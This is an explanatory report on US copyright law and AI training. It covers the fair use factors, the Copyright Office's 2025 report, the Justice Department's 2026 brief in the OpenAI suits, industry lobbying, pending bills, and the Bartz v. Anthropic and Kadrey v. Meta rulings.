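# AI developers and copyright law in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan

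## Copyright and AI training: the basics

Copyright gives the author of an original work, such as a book, a song or a photograph, the exclusive right to copy it, adapt it, distribute it, and perform or display it in public. Authors often sell or license these rights to publishers or record labels, or leave them to heirs, so the rightsholder (the person or company that owns the copyright) may not be the author. Anyone else who wants to copy the work needs permission from the rightsholder, who usually charges for it, unless the law allows that use without permission.

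Developers, the companies that train AI models, copy millions of books, articles, pictures and recordings, mostly without a licence. They say the law already permits this. Many rightsholders disagree and have filed dozens of lawsuits in the United States alone. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, found that American courts had not settled the question as of 5 November 2026. The European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan have also faced it, with different results. Both sides have a commercial interest in the outcome and spend money to influence it.

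### One novel, copied at four points

Raymond Chandler's 1939 detective novel *The Big Sleep* is under copyright in the United States until the end of 2034. A developer building a chatbot might copy it when acquiring the text, when training the model, when the model produces output, and when the chatbot fetches documents to help with an answer. The U.S. Copyright Office, the federal agency that registers copyrights, gives the fullest official account of these steps in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, which it released in May 2025 after taking comments from companies, artists and scholars.

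The developer first needs the text as a file. It might license an electronic copy, buy a paperback and scan it, or download a dataset compiled by someone else. One such dataset, Books3, holds 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source. Some developers have gone straight to shadow libraries, the websites that distribute books or articles without the rightsholders' permission. Whatever the source, the developer makes more copies as it moves the file between storage systems, converts its format and removes unwanted material. Each of these copies is a reproduction, and hardly anyone who wrote to the Office disputed that. Deleting the file afterwards does not change whether the copying infringed.

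A developer can infringe copyright by the way it acquires works, even when training on them is lawful. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025), the judge found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not.

For training, the developer copies the dataset again, to fast storage, and feeds it to the model in batches. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token Chandler wrote and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more likely next time. Some of the copies last only moments, and American courts disagree about how long a copy must last to count under copyright law (one found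 1.2 seconds in a buffer too short). This matters little, because the developer has already made longer-lasting copies.

It matters much more whether the finished weights are themselves a copy of the novel. Google told the U.S. Copyright Office that no copy of the training data is present in a model, and OpenAI called weights "large strings of numbers". But models sometimes memorise text, and if a model can recite the opening of *The Big Sleep* without the user supplying it, the weights must contain that text in some form. Researchers gave Meta's Llama 3 the first word of Noam Chomsky's example sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". The model put a 20% probability on "green" and more than 90% on each word after that. Meta cited a study with a memorisation rate of about 1%, but that study's dataset held over 200 million documents, so even 1% may be a lot of text. The Office concluded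 that copying the weights infringes only where the model has memorised substantial protected expression.

An AI model's output can infringe copyright. A chatbot that prints the first chapter of a Raymond Chandler novel on request has probably infringed the reproduction right, and one that prints a close adaptation may have infringed the right to make derivative works (adaptations). A new story about a weary private detective in Los Angeles probably does not infringe, because copyright protects Chandler's expression but not the genre, his ideas or his general style.

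In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a chatbot fetches current documents to help it write an answer. If a user asks how *The Big Sleep* ends, the system may search the web, retrieve the full text of a review or plot summary, and give it to the model along with the question. Other systems copy documents into a database beforehand and search that. Both methods make copies, which can include works the developer never trained on. News publishers are especially worried about RAG because a good summary of this morning's article can replace a visit to the newspaper's site.

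### Two kinds of legal permission

A developer without a licence for *The Big Sleep* may still be allowed to use it under either a listed exception or an open-ended standard in the law.

A listed exception is a provision in a statute that names a permitted act and its conditions. Britain has one for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of many works to extract patterns or information. According to the UK Intellectual Property Office's guide *Exceptions to copyright* (2014), researchers may copy any work they have the right to read in order to mine it for non-commercial research. Publishers cannot forbid this by contract. For example, a linguist who has bought *The Big Sleep* could copy it to study Chandler's slang, but the exception would not cover a company building a chatbot for sale. The EU's exception also covers commercial mining unless the rightsholder opts out, and Japan's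 is broader still.

The American rule, fair use, is an open standard that Congress wrote without naming any technology. The Copyright Act lists four factors, which a judge weighs together for the particular use, and the copier has the burden of proving that the use is fair.

Developers and rightsholders lobby ministers and legislators over the wording of a listed exception before it is enacted. Under fair use in the United States, a judge decides case by case after the copying has taken place, so briefs and test cases matter more. Companies still lobby in Washington, but they can get what they want there without a new statute.

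### The four fair use factors

Most of the argument is about one factor, the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Judges ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that it copies for a different purpose from the original's. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, a 1994 case about a parody, the Supreme Court contrasted a work that merely supersedes the original with one that adds something new. In the *Google Books* case of 2015, an appeal court found it "highly transformative" to scan millions of books so that people could search them. In 2023, the Supreme Court narrowed the idea in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*. Andy Warhol had made a portrait of the musician Prince from Lynn Goldsmith's photograph, and the foundation licensed it to a magazine. The portrait served much the same purpose as the photograph, so the Court held that Warhol's new expression was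 not enough for this factor to favor the foundation.

The U.S. Copyright Office treated whether AI training is transformative as a matter of degree. It wrote that it is hard to compare copies of the novel *The Big Sleep* with a model that can translate emails or correct grammar and not perceive a transformation. Training a model to moderate online content is at the most transformative end, and tuning one on a popular animated series so that it draws the same characters is at the other. In between, a model trained on works of one type to please the same audience is "at best, modestly transformative". By that reasoning, a general chatbot has a better case than a program trained on detective novels to write more of them.

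The Third Circuit has since emphasized the same distinction. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court, held that a legal-research startup had not made fair use of a rival's material, because it copied for a highly similar purpose and hoped to compete directly. The court added that the case did not concern generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

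The purpose factor also covers commerciality and lawful access. A use is commercial if the user profits from the work "without paying the customary price", and a paid chatbot fits that description fairly well. If the developer knowingly took the novel from a pirate site, the Copyright Office would count that against fair use, but would not treat it as decisive.

The nature of the copyrighted work weighs against the developer, because novels are closer to the core of copyright than computer code or factual reports. Chandler's book came out long ago, which helps the developer a little because judges are stricter about unpublished work. This factor rarely settles a case.

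The judge next considers the amount and substantiality of the portion used in relation to the whole. The developer copied all of *The Big Sleep*, which ordinarily counts against it. Google also copied whole books, but a book search engine cannot work otherwise, and Google showed users only three snippets per search, each about an eighth of a page. Training a language model requires a great many books, but not *The Big Sleep* or any other particular one. The music publishers' association NMPA argued to the Copyright Office that this makes the case for copying whole works weaker than Google's, and the book publishers' association AAP added that fair use "should not provide a 'volume discount'". The Office accepted that copying entire works on a huge scale could still be reasonable where the purpose is transformative.

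The last factor is the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value. A chatbot that recites a novel could reduce its sales, but one that never does may not, so rightsholders also point to the licence fee that the developer would otherwise have paid. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a rightsholders' group, told the court hearing the suits against OpenAI that robust licensing markets for AI training already exist. The copyright scholar Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, agrees that some concentrated sources such as Reddit can sell access, but says the deals cover a tiny fraction of what leading models need. The lost-fee argument is also somewhat circular, since a developer owes the fee only if it needed the licence. Rightsholders also argue market dilution, the theory that AI output harms authors by flooding their market with competing works, even if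 none is a copy.

### The argument from non-expressive use

Developers and some scholars make an argument that applies to several factors at once. Copyright protects expression, not facts or ideas, by letting authors control how their expression reaches the public. A machine that copies a novel to calculate patterns in language does not show the novel to anyone. On this view, the copying does no harm that copyright recognises, however many books it involves. Sag, who has written about such cases since 2009, calls this non-expressive use and traces it through American rulings on search engines, plagiarism detectors and the reverse engineering of software.

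Companies made the same case to the U.S. Copyright Office. Anthropic said it used works to analyse statistical relationships between words and concepts, and that this was unrelated to any expressive purpose. Google described training as taking works apart to build a mathematical model of language. Meta said the process resembles human learning.

The MPA, the film studios' association, objected that no court has ever adopted a doctrine of non-expressive use. Courts consider transformation along with three other factors. The Authors Guild said that developers seek out published books for their expression, since good prose teaches a model to write. AAP went further, arguing that an author's ideas are free to all but that training extracts the author's exact words in their exact order.

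The Office sided with the objectors, at least where the finished model generates expressive content. It observed that models train on passages hundreds of thousands of tokens long and so absorb how writers select and arrange words, which it called "the essence of linguistic expression". It also rejected the comparison with human learning, reasoning that a student may not copy a whole library to study. The US Department of Justice took a different view on 1 September 2026. In a statement of interest, a brief giving the US government's view in a lawsuit to which it is not a party, it told the court in the OpenAI suits that training is highly transformative.

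Much of the disagreement is about whether a judge should consider training alone or together with the model's purpose. The Justice Department separates the two and treats an infringing output as its own wrong. The Copyright Office reads *Warhol* as requiring courts to consider the ultimate use. The argument that training is a non-expressive use is strongest for a general model that does not reproduce its sources. Memorisation weakens the argument, because some of Chandler's expression then reaches readers.

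### What the answer is worth

American copyright law lets a rightsholder who wins choose statutory damages, a sum within a fixed range, instead of proving an actual loss. The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 504* (2024) sets the range at $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. An infringer who had no reason to know they were infringing may owe as little as $200, according to the Copyright Alliance, but not if the work carries a proper copyright notice. An infringer owes one award for each work, however many times they infringed it, according to legislative notes reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database. The total therefore depends on the number of different books in the dataset.

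Suppose that a court found infringement for every book in Books3, and that each counted as a separate work.

| Award per work | Total for 196,640 books |
|---|---|
| $750 (minimum) | $147 million |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $5.9 billion |
| $150,000 (wilful maximum) | $29.5 billion |

No real case would look quite like this. Only works in the lawsuit count, and American law generally requires the rightsholder to have registered the work in time, which would exclude many of the books. But some training sets are much larger than Books3. In 2022 Google researchers described one with 4 million books, for which the minimum award would total $3 billion.

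The width of the range matters as much as its top. The legal scholars Samuelson and Wheatland call the United States an outlier for offering damages in this way, and note that judges get little guidance on how to choose an amount within the range. A developer that loses on fair use could owe a sum it can easily afford or one that would bankrupt most companies, and its lawyers cannot predict which. The venture capital firm a16z told the Copyright Office that imposing the cost of liability on developers would "kill or significantly hamper" their models. The firm invests in AI companies and has an obvious interest in saying so, but the size of the possible damages gives the worry some basis. The stakes are comparable for rightsholders, because a clear win for fair use would take away much of their power to charge for training.

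### How a company can press on the law

With that much at stake, companies do more than argue in court. They have several means of influencing the law:

- They write to officials, alone or through trade bodies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all sent comments to the Copyright Office. Trade bodies also argue in public, as in CCIA's *AI and Copyrights* (2026), an article that a technology industry association published on 3 November 2026, with the OpenAI litigation still undecided.
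- They pay lobbyists and spend on politics. US lobbying disclosures give a total and a list of subjects, so the share that went on copyright is usually guesswork.
- They choose which lawsuits to fight. A company can defend a case with good facts all the way up, and settle one with bad facts before an appeal court rules.
- They copy first and argue later. By the time a judge hears the case, the product may have millions of users, and an order to withdraw it looks drastic.
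- They promise investment, or warn that they will train elsewhere. The chipmaker Qualcomm told the Copyright Office that an unfavourable or uncertain law would create "unavoidable incentives" to move AI development to other countries.
- They fund research. Rightsholders complain of "data laundering", in which a company pays a nonprofit to build a dataset for research and then trains a commercial model on it. The Office's answer was to look at the financial relationships between the parties.
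- They sign private licences. A licence secures the data and may placate a likely plaintiff. It also gives rightsholders evidence that a licensing market exists, which they can use against every developer that has not signed.

Rightsholders use most of these means too, though only developers can copy first. Rightsholders comment, lobby, sue, settle and license. The Copyright Alliance's brief against OpenAI is one example.

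### Three tests of influence

A company can do all of this without changing anything, because officials and judges might have reached the same view without its help. The case that firms had influence is stronger if they made the argument before officials did, the official position moved afterwards, and there is no rival explanation, such as existing doctrine or lobbying by the other side.

The Justice Department's statement of interest meets the test of timing, because developers had told the Copyright Office in 2023 that training was transformative, almost three years before the Department said so. It is less clear whether the statement meets the test of movement. The Department was friendlier to developers in 2026 than the Copyright Office had been in 2025, but these are separate bodies, and a disagreement between them is weaker evidence than one body changing its position. There is also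 a strong rival explanation. Sag says that much of the Department's argument tracks a principle that scholars have urged for well over a decade, and courts had accepted similar reasoning about search engines before anyone sued over a chatbot. A proposal that officials took from a company's submission, and that no court or scholar had made before, would be better evidence of influence.

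## How the US government came to back AI training as fair use

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what it should put in its AI Action Plan, a policy document that President Trump had ordered the month before. After comments closed on 15 March, NITRD, the federal research office that collected them, published 10,068. Some came from the largest AI developers, which asked the government to protect their freedom to train on copyrighted works. The Copyright Office, the President and the White House then each took a position, not all of them in agreement, and on 1 September 2026 the Justice Department told a federal court in New York that such training is fair use.

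### What the developers asked for

OpenAI made the most detailed request. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, argued that its models extract patterns and linguistic structures from existing works without reproducing the works for the public, and so leave their commercial value intact. He wanted the government to stop other countries from imposing their copyright rules on American firms, track how much data those firms could get, and release more of its own data. He also asked it to monitor ongoing litigation at home and to weigh in "where fundamental, pro-innovation principles are at risk". That litigation included a lawsuit The New York Times had filed against OpenAI in 2023.

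Google's 12-page paper made a more general request, backing exceptions for training on "copyrighted, publicly available material", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Engadget's *OpenAI and Google ask for a government exemption* reports that Google called fair use and text-and-data-mining exceptions "balanced copyright rules" that had been critical to AI. Meta sought a quicker measure, an executive order declaring that training is fair use, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* and PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. Executive orders direct federal agencies, but judges decide what the Copyright Act means, so the order would mainly have signaled the administration's view to them.

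Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Midjourney, Microsoft and OpenAI also wrote jointly through a coalition, AI Progress. In its *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), the coalition asked policymakers to affirm that training on publicly available works is fair use and to reject statutory licensing, under which the law itself grants permission and the user pays a set royalty. Besides its legal objections, the coalition argued that existing schemes may cover millions of works, but one for AI training would have to pay out on billions, many of them anonymous or unclaimed. It also asked for protection against laws that force developers to disclose their training data, which it said would give confidential information to foreign rivals.

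### The argument from competition with China

Much of Lehane's argument rested on competition with China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model that he rated as at best equal to several American ones, and he took it as proof that the American lead was narrow. He argued that Chinese developers would train on copyrighted works regardless of American law, so a strict rule would hold back only American companies. If those companies lost fair use, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over".

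A developer that loses on fair use can no longer use the data for free, but it can still buy licences. The harm to American companies therefore depends on what the licences would cost and how much of the data they could cover, and Lehane estimated neither. Platformer's columnist found it absurd to suggest that America would immediately lose to China if its companies had to pay. He added that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before it became well known. He was right about copyright, since both companies had told the Copyright Office in 2023 that training was fair use.

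News/Media Alliance, a trade body for more than 2,200 American publishers, wrote in its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) that this argument "wrongly suggests that American AI cannot compete without violating our laws". The Alliance pointed to more than 100 publicly reported licensing deals as evidence that developers could pay. It asked the government to support voluntary licensing and to promote transparency about training data, because publishers cannot negotiate over copying they do not know about.

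Both sides opposed the European opt-out, OpenAI because it makes the supply of data unpredictable and the Alliance because it makes publishers police every crawler. Both also said that existing American law was adequate. The Alliance wrote that the disputes were "best left to the courts", and quoted OpenAI's and Meta's own 2023 comments to show that developers had thought so too.

More than 400 Hollywood figures, including Ben Stiller and Cynthia Erivo, signed a letter against weakening copyright, and two newspaper groups ran editorials on the same side. Library associations, which have no AI models to sell, supported the developers. In the Library Copyright Alliance's *LCA Comments on Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they said that courts should treat the ingestion of content for many AI activities as fair use.

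### The Copyright Office report and the dismissal of its director

The Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress, released its report on AI training on 9 May 2025. It rejected the comparison with human learning and accepted market dilution as a harm that judges could weigh. It expected some training to be fair use and some not. The Office said that commercial use of vast numbers of works to make competing content, especially when the works were accessed illegally, "goes beyond established fair use boundaries". It did not ask Congress to act, and recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention.

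President Trump dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights and head of the Office, the next day. Joe Morelle, a Democratic congressman, accused Trump of removing her because she would not approve Elon Musk's plans to train AI on copyrighted works. The timing supports this, but her removal may instead be connected to that of Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress, who had appointed her. Trump had dismissed Hayden two days before Perlmutter, and the White House's stated reasons for dismissing Hayden had nothing to do with AI.

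Perlmutter sued, arguing that only a lawfully appointed Librarian could remove her. In September 2025 a divided appeals court let her keep working while the case continued, and it was still under way a year later (Fischer and Flynn, 2026, *Scoop*, Axios). The government's main expert body on copyright, which she headed, had reached a view that developers disliked. The Justice Department set out the opposite view while she was in court against the President over her job.

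### The President's remarks and the March 2026 framework

The White House published the Action Plan on 23 July 2025 without taking a position on copyright and training, but Trump took one in a speech the same day. He said it was "not doable" to run a successful AI program while paying for every article or book the AI had read, and that China did not pay for them. He argued that a person who reads a book gains knowledge without breaking copyright law, and that AI should be able to do the same, although it should not copy or plagiarise an article. Meta had already made the comparison with human learning to the Copyright Office, and Lehane had built his section on copyright around the "freedom to learn".

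The administration put its view in writing on 20 March 2026 in the White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress that a December 2025 executive order had called for. The framework's copyright section has four parts.

- Training: the administration "believes" that training on copyrighted material does not violate copyright law, but acknowledges arguments to the contrary and supports letting the courts decide. It asks Congress to do nothing that would affect their decision on fair use.
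- Licensing: Congress should consider letting rightsholders bargain collectively with AI companies "without incurring antitrust liability". Any such law should not say when a developer needs a licence, or whether it needs one at all.
- Digital replicas: Congress should consider protecting people against unauthorised AI copies of their voice or likeness, with exceptions for parody, news and other protected speech.
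- Monitoring: Congress should follow the court cases and consider whether creators need more protection.

The request that Congress stay out suited developers. Two federal judges in California had already ruled, in June 2025, that training on books was fair use in the cases before them, while the main bills in Congress would have made developers liable or exposed their training records. But developers did not get the official affirmation they had wanted, because the government stated only a belief and included the opposing arguments, which committed it to very little.

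The licensing proposal was closer to what publishers wanted. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree on prices, so a hundred newspapers that jointly demanded a fee from OpenAI would risk a lawsuit. News publishers had already asked Congress for this kind of exemption to bargain with Google and Facebook, in the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act. The limit on the White House's version makes it much less useful to publishers, because the companies they bargained with might not need a license.

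The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found in *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) that the framework's copyright proposals largely left the question to the courts. It noted that the White House had offered no legislative text, and thought adoption in an election year highly unlikely.

### The Justice Department's argument

A federal statute lets the Department attend to the interests of the United States in any pending lawsuit, so it did not need the judge's permission to file. Sag notes that the government rarely uses this power and that the judge is free to ignore the filing. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, in *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, describes this filing as apparently the first direct federal intervention in the AI training cases. According to Albanese (2026), in *U.S. Department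 of Justice Files Legal Brief*, the Department filed three days before the parties' motions for summary judgment were due, so the judge had the filing as he began to consider fair use.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) opens with the policy argument that AI matters to national security, and that legal rules making it harder to develop at home give an advantage to foreign adversaries without such rules. The department also argued that if developers had to pay copyright owners for training, perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford it, and most of the money would go to "old mainstream media companies", which own the most text. Small publishers would be worse off, it argued, because they earn little from licensing and benefit from cheap AI tools.

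Even some who agreed with the Department on the law disliked its security argument. In Techdirt's *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* (2026), the longtime fair use advocate Mike Masnick called the security argument weak and unnecessary, but thought the point about competition was "the whole ballgame". Both arguments depend on how much licensing would cost and whether it is possible. In a footnote, the Department took no position on whether a licensing system would be feasible, but asserted that one would "at least hamper innovation". Vivek Shah, chief executive of Ziff Davis, a publisher that is also suing OpenAI, called the government's argument muddled for this reason. The criticism is fair, since a cheap and workable system would do little harm to American competitiveness.

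The Department's legal argument starts from the purpose of the copying. A newspaper article informs or entertains readers, whereas a developer copies it to teach a model statistical patterns in vocabulary, syntax and knowledge. The Department compared this with *Google v. Oracle*, a 2021 case in which the Supreme Court allowed Google to copy some of Oracle's code exactly so that programmers could use familiar commands on a new platform. It reasoned that if Google's copying was transformative, so is training. On this argument, OpenAI's profits do not change the answer, because a use's commercial nature matters less the more transformative the use is.

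The Department's argument depends mostly on its next step, that a court must judge each use separately, so that nothing a model produces later can make the training unfair. It relied on the *Google Books* decision, where the judges assessed the search function, the snippets and the libraries' downloads one by one. But those judges found all three uses fair, so they never had to decide what happens when a lawful copy is a step towards an unlawful one. The Copyright Office's reading of *Warhol* supports the opposite view, and Judge Stein, who is hearing the OpenAI suits, would have to choose between the two.

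When training is judged separately from a model's output, the remaining fair use factors readily favour the developer. Training shows the public none of the text, so copying whole works matters little. Training also cannot replace sales, which is the harm the Department thought the fourth factor covers. The Department rejected market dilution, arguing that output which merely competes with an author, without resembling the author's expression, causes no harm that copyright recognises. Its example was Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. If dilution counted, the Department argued, she would have owed Hemingway for everything she later published.

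Didion's example shows that a writer who learns from an author's style owes that author nothing, which nobody in the litigation disputes. It is less useful on the question of scale, because one writer cannot produce enough stories to lower the price of everyone else's. The Department replied that the law protects authors from copying but not from competition on any scale, and that any change is up to Congress. Six months earlier, the White House had asked Congress not to influence how the courts decide the question.

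Lastly, the Department weighed the benefits to the public, which *Google v. Oracle* allows a court to consider under the fourth factor. It wrote that the benefits of using language models in science, art and national security far outweigh any competitive harm, even if such harm counts in the analysis. It cited scientific breakthroughs but did not try to measure the benefits or the harm.

### What the Department left out

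The Department described three stages at which a developer uses works (acquisition, training and output) but argued only about training. It did not address whether a developer may download books from a shadow library. Developers are most exposed to liability over how they acquire works, as Anthropic's loss over its pirated library in *Bartz* shows. A judge could accept all of the Department's argument and still hold OpenAI liable for how it obtained the works.

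It conceded that output may not be fair use if a model reconstructs and distributes a protected work, but called such output anomalous. It argued in a footnote that a "tiny sliver" of such output could not justify a remedy that threatened training. It did not discuss whether a model that has memorised an article contains a copy of that article, which was one of the Copyright Office's main concerns.

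The Department also declined to take on the companies' liability. When a contractor copies a work with the government's authorisation, the rightsholder must sue the government instead of the contractor. The Department said the government had not authorised any of the activities in the OpenAI suits, so developers could not use its support to make taxpayers pay the damages.

The Department cited the March framework for the claim that training "does not violate copyright laws". It left out the rest of the sentence, which begins "Although the Administration believes" and goes on to acknowledge contrary arguments and leave the matter to the courts. Filing the brief did not contradict the framework, since a brief helps a court decide, but the Department gave Judge Stein a firmer account of the President's policy than the White House had published.

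### Who signed it, and who did not know

The statement's signature block names Stanley Woodward, the Associate Attorney General; Brett Shumate, who heads the Civil Division; and Michael Weisbuch, Woodward's senior counsel, who signed it. According to Fischer and Flynn, career antitrust attorneys sign many such statements, but none signed this one, even though competition was one of the Department's main points.

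Their sources also said the filing surprised the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office, which advises the President on intellectual property. Both offices declined to comment and the Justice Department did not respond, so the account rests on unnamed sources. It fits the Department's brusque treatment of the Copyright Office's report. In a footnote, the Department wrote that Perlmutter's understanding "does not warrant deference", called her reasoning threadbare, and mentioned that she was challenging her removal.

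If the account is right, a small group of senior officials decided the government's position on AI training without consulting the two agencies that know most about copyright. That would have made outside influence easier, because there were fewer people to persuade and nobody whose job was to raise objections, but it is not evidence that a company persuaded them. Fischer and Flynn did not report who had proposed the brief.

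In ABC News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026), a Times spokesman responded that the administration was siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies" against the creators whose work those companies had stolen, and said that both AI and creators could thrive if the companies paid fairly.

### How far the companies' requests explain the result

Some requests came true and others did not, and the publishers got something too.

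| Who asked in March 2025 | Request | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Lehane, for OpenAI | Weigh in on lawsuits | The Justice Department filed its brief in September 2026 |
| AI Progress | Affirm that training is fair use | The White House stated a belief; the Justice Department argued it in court |
| Meta | Declare it by executive order | The White House left the question to the courts |
| AI Progress | Reject statutory licensing | The White House suggested only voluntary bargaining |
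| News/Media Alliance | Leave the disputes to the courts | The White House did so in March 2026 |
| News/Media Alliance | Promote transparency about training data | The White House left it out of its copyright proposals |

The match in the top row is the best evidence of influence. Lehane asked the government to intervene in litigation, and eighteen months later it intervened in his company's case, on the company's side. The request therefore passes the test of timing. The test of movement is clearer here than in a comparison between the Justice Department and the Copyright Office, because every step was taken by the same administration. Its Action Plan did not mention training, but the President spoke in developers' favour the same day. The White House gave their position qualified support eight months later, and the Justice Department dropped the qualification in September 2026.

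The similar wording is weak evidence that the government took its arguments from the companies. AI Progress wrote that models rely on "patterns, structures, and relationships" instead of expression, and the Justice Department wrote of "statistical patterns in written text". Both cited *Google v. Oracle* and *Google Books*, and both quoted the same passage of a 1976 House report about "rapid technological change", but any competent lawyer defending fair use would cite these sources. Lehane also borrowed from the government, opening his letter with a sentence from Trump's January 2025 executive order about sustaining America's global AI dominance. The Justice Department quoted the same sentence, and so did the News/Media Alliance, which wanted the opposite result.

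The Department did cite some public company documents to support minor points. It cited one web page from OpenAI and one from Anthropic to show that language models produce scientific breakthroughs. It also cited slides that OpenAI had filed in the case to support the claim that OpenAI takes steps to prevent its models from reproducing works.

The rival explanations are strong. Two trial judges had already called training highly transformative, and the Department quoted both. It took part of its case against market dilution from an article by Edward Lee, a law professor who had testified before a Senate subcommittee. The day after the filing, his website, ChatGPT Is Eating the World, published a page-by-page summary of the brief, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (2026). The administration also has its own quarrel with the press. The complaints about subsidies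 for mainstream media appear in neither OpenAI's submission nor the coalition's, and Trump had himself sued The New York Times in 2025. Fischer and Flynn see the brief as part of a pattern of interventions in media cases, including one in 2025 that supported an antitrust claim against several news outlets.

The companies probably did more to get the government to take a position than to shape that position. Scholars and judges had made the legal argument before September 2026, and the attack on old media came from the administration's own politics. But OpenAI had asked the Justice Department to file in these lawsuits as part of a national AI strategy, which no scholar or judge had done.

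### What lobbying disclosures show

US law requires companies to report their spending on federal lobbying each quarter. OpenAI reported $1.76 million for 2024, the last full year before the Action Plan comments, up from $260,000 in 2023. Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta reported about $24 million, but it also lobbies on privacy, child safety, antitrust and many other issues.

The lobbying reports do not show what Meta or OpenAI spent on fair use, because copyright shares a subject code with patents and trademarks and the reports give no amount for any code. They also leave out much of the activity described above. Under the statute, written answers to public requests for comments, such as the March 2025 submissions, do not count as lobbying contacts, and neither does litigation spending. Companies can also work through coalitions such as AI Progress, a nonprofit of a type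 that need not name its donors publicly. The government's file name for AI Progress's submission includes "Avoq", the name of a Washington public affairs firm.

Election spending is larger and even harder to connect with copyright. In August 2025 the venture capital firm a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million in commitments. Its stated aim was a single national approach to AI instead of separate state laws. In early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side of that argument, although OpenAI and Anthropic both tell courts that training is fair use. A committee's reports list its donors and the races it spent on, but not what the donors wanted on any one issue.

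Rightsholders' lobbying reports have the same weakness. Comcast owns the Universal film studio and sells broadband, and its reported total covers both businesses. Even a large total would be weak evidence of influence, because access to a few senior officials can cost almost nothing.

### The bills in Congress

Rightsholders have done better in Congress than with the administration, at least in finding sponsors for bills. At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 July 2025, the attorney Maxwell Pritt accused Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic of "the largest domestic piracy of intellectual property in our nation's history". The novelist David Baldacci said he had found that an AI system could generate storylines that ripped off his work, and that it felt like theft. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) sets out the main proposals as they stood on 26 November 2026.

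The TRAIN Act would let rightsholders who believe in good faith that a developer trained on their work obtain a subpoena for its training records, and a court could presume copying if the developer refused. Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced the bill in July 2025, and Representatives Madeleine Dean, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House in January 2026. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Recording Academy and the Authors Guild support it. The bill would leave the courts to decide whether training is fair use, which is consistent with the White House's request, but it conflicts with the developers' request for protection against forced disclosure.

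The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act goes much further. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2025. It would let people sue a company that trained AI on their personal data or copyrighted works without their express consent. A developer could then win a copyright case on fair use and still owe damages under the new law. The White House asked Congress not to take this kind of action.

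Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and a sponsor of the TRAIN Act, has written a longer discussion draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, that would also impose liability for training on copyrighted material. The draft contradicts the President's stated view on training. Congress cannot vote on it until someone introduces it as a bill.

None of these had become law by late November 2026. The Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers, reported that month that copyright law applied to AI through existing doctrine and not through any AI statute. Republican sponsors have not overcome resistance from the Republican White House, which wants Congress to wait. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless they pass first, and their sponsors will then have to reintroduce them.

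## Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta: two rulings and a settlement

Two judges of the same federal court in San Francisco had already ruled on AI training when the White House proposed in 2026 to leave the issue to the courts. On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup decided *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by three authors. Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen. Both held that the developer's training on the authors' books was fair use. They disagreed about books taken from shadow libraries, and about whether copyright law recognises harm from a flood of AI-written books. Although it had won on training, Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over how it had obtained books.

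### Where the books came from

A New York court held Library Genesis (LibGen), one of the best-known shadow libraries, liable for wilful infringement in 2017. In 2022, American prosecutors indicted the founders of another, Z-Library. People often download these collections by torrent, which gathers small pieces of each file from many other users. Typical torrent software also sends pieces to other users unless someone changes the settings. A company that torrents a library may therefore distribute books as well as copy them, and distribution is a separate right under copyright law.

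In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how Anthropic acquired pirated books. Ben Mann, a cofounder, downloaded the Books3 dataset within weeks of the company's founding in early 2021. That June he downloaded at least five million copies of books from LibGen, and in July 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). The company knew that all three sources were pirated. It could have bought the books, but preferred to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "legal/practice/business slog".

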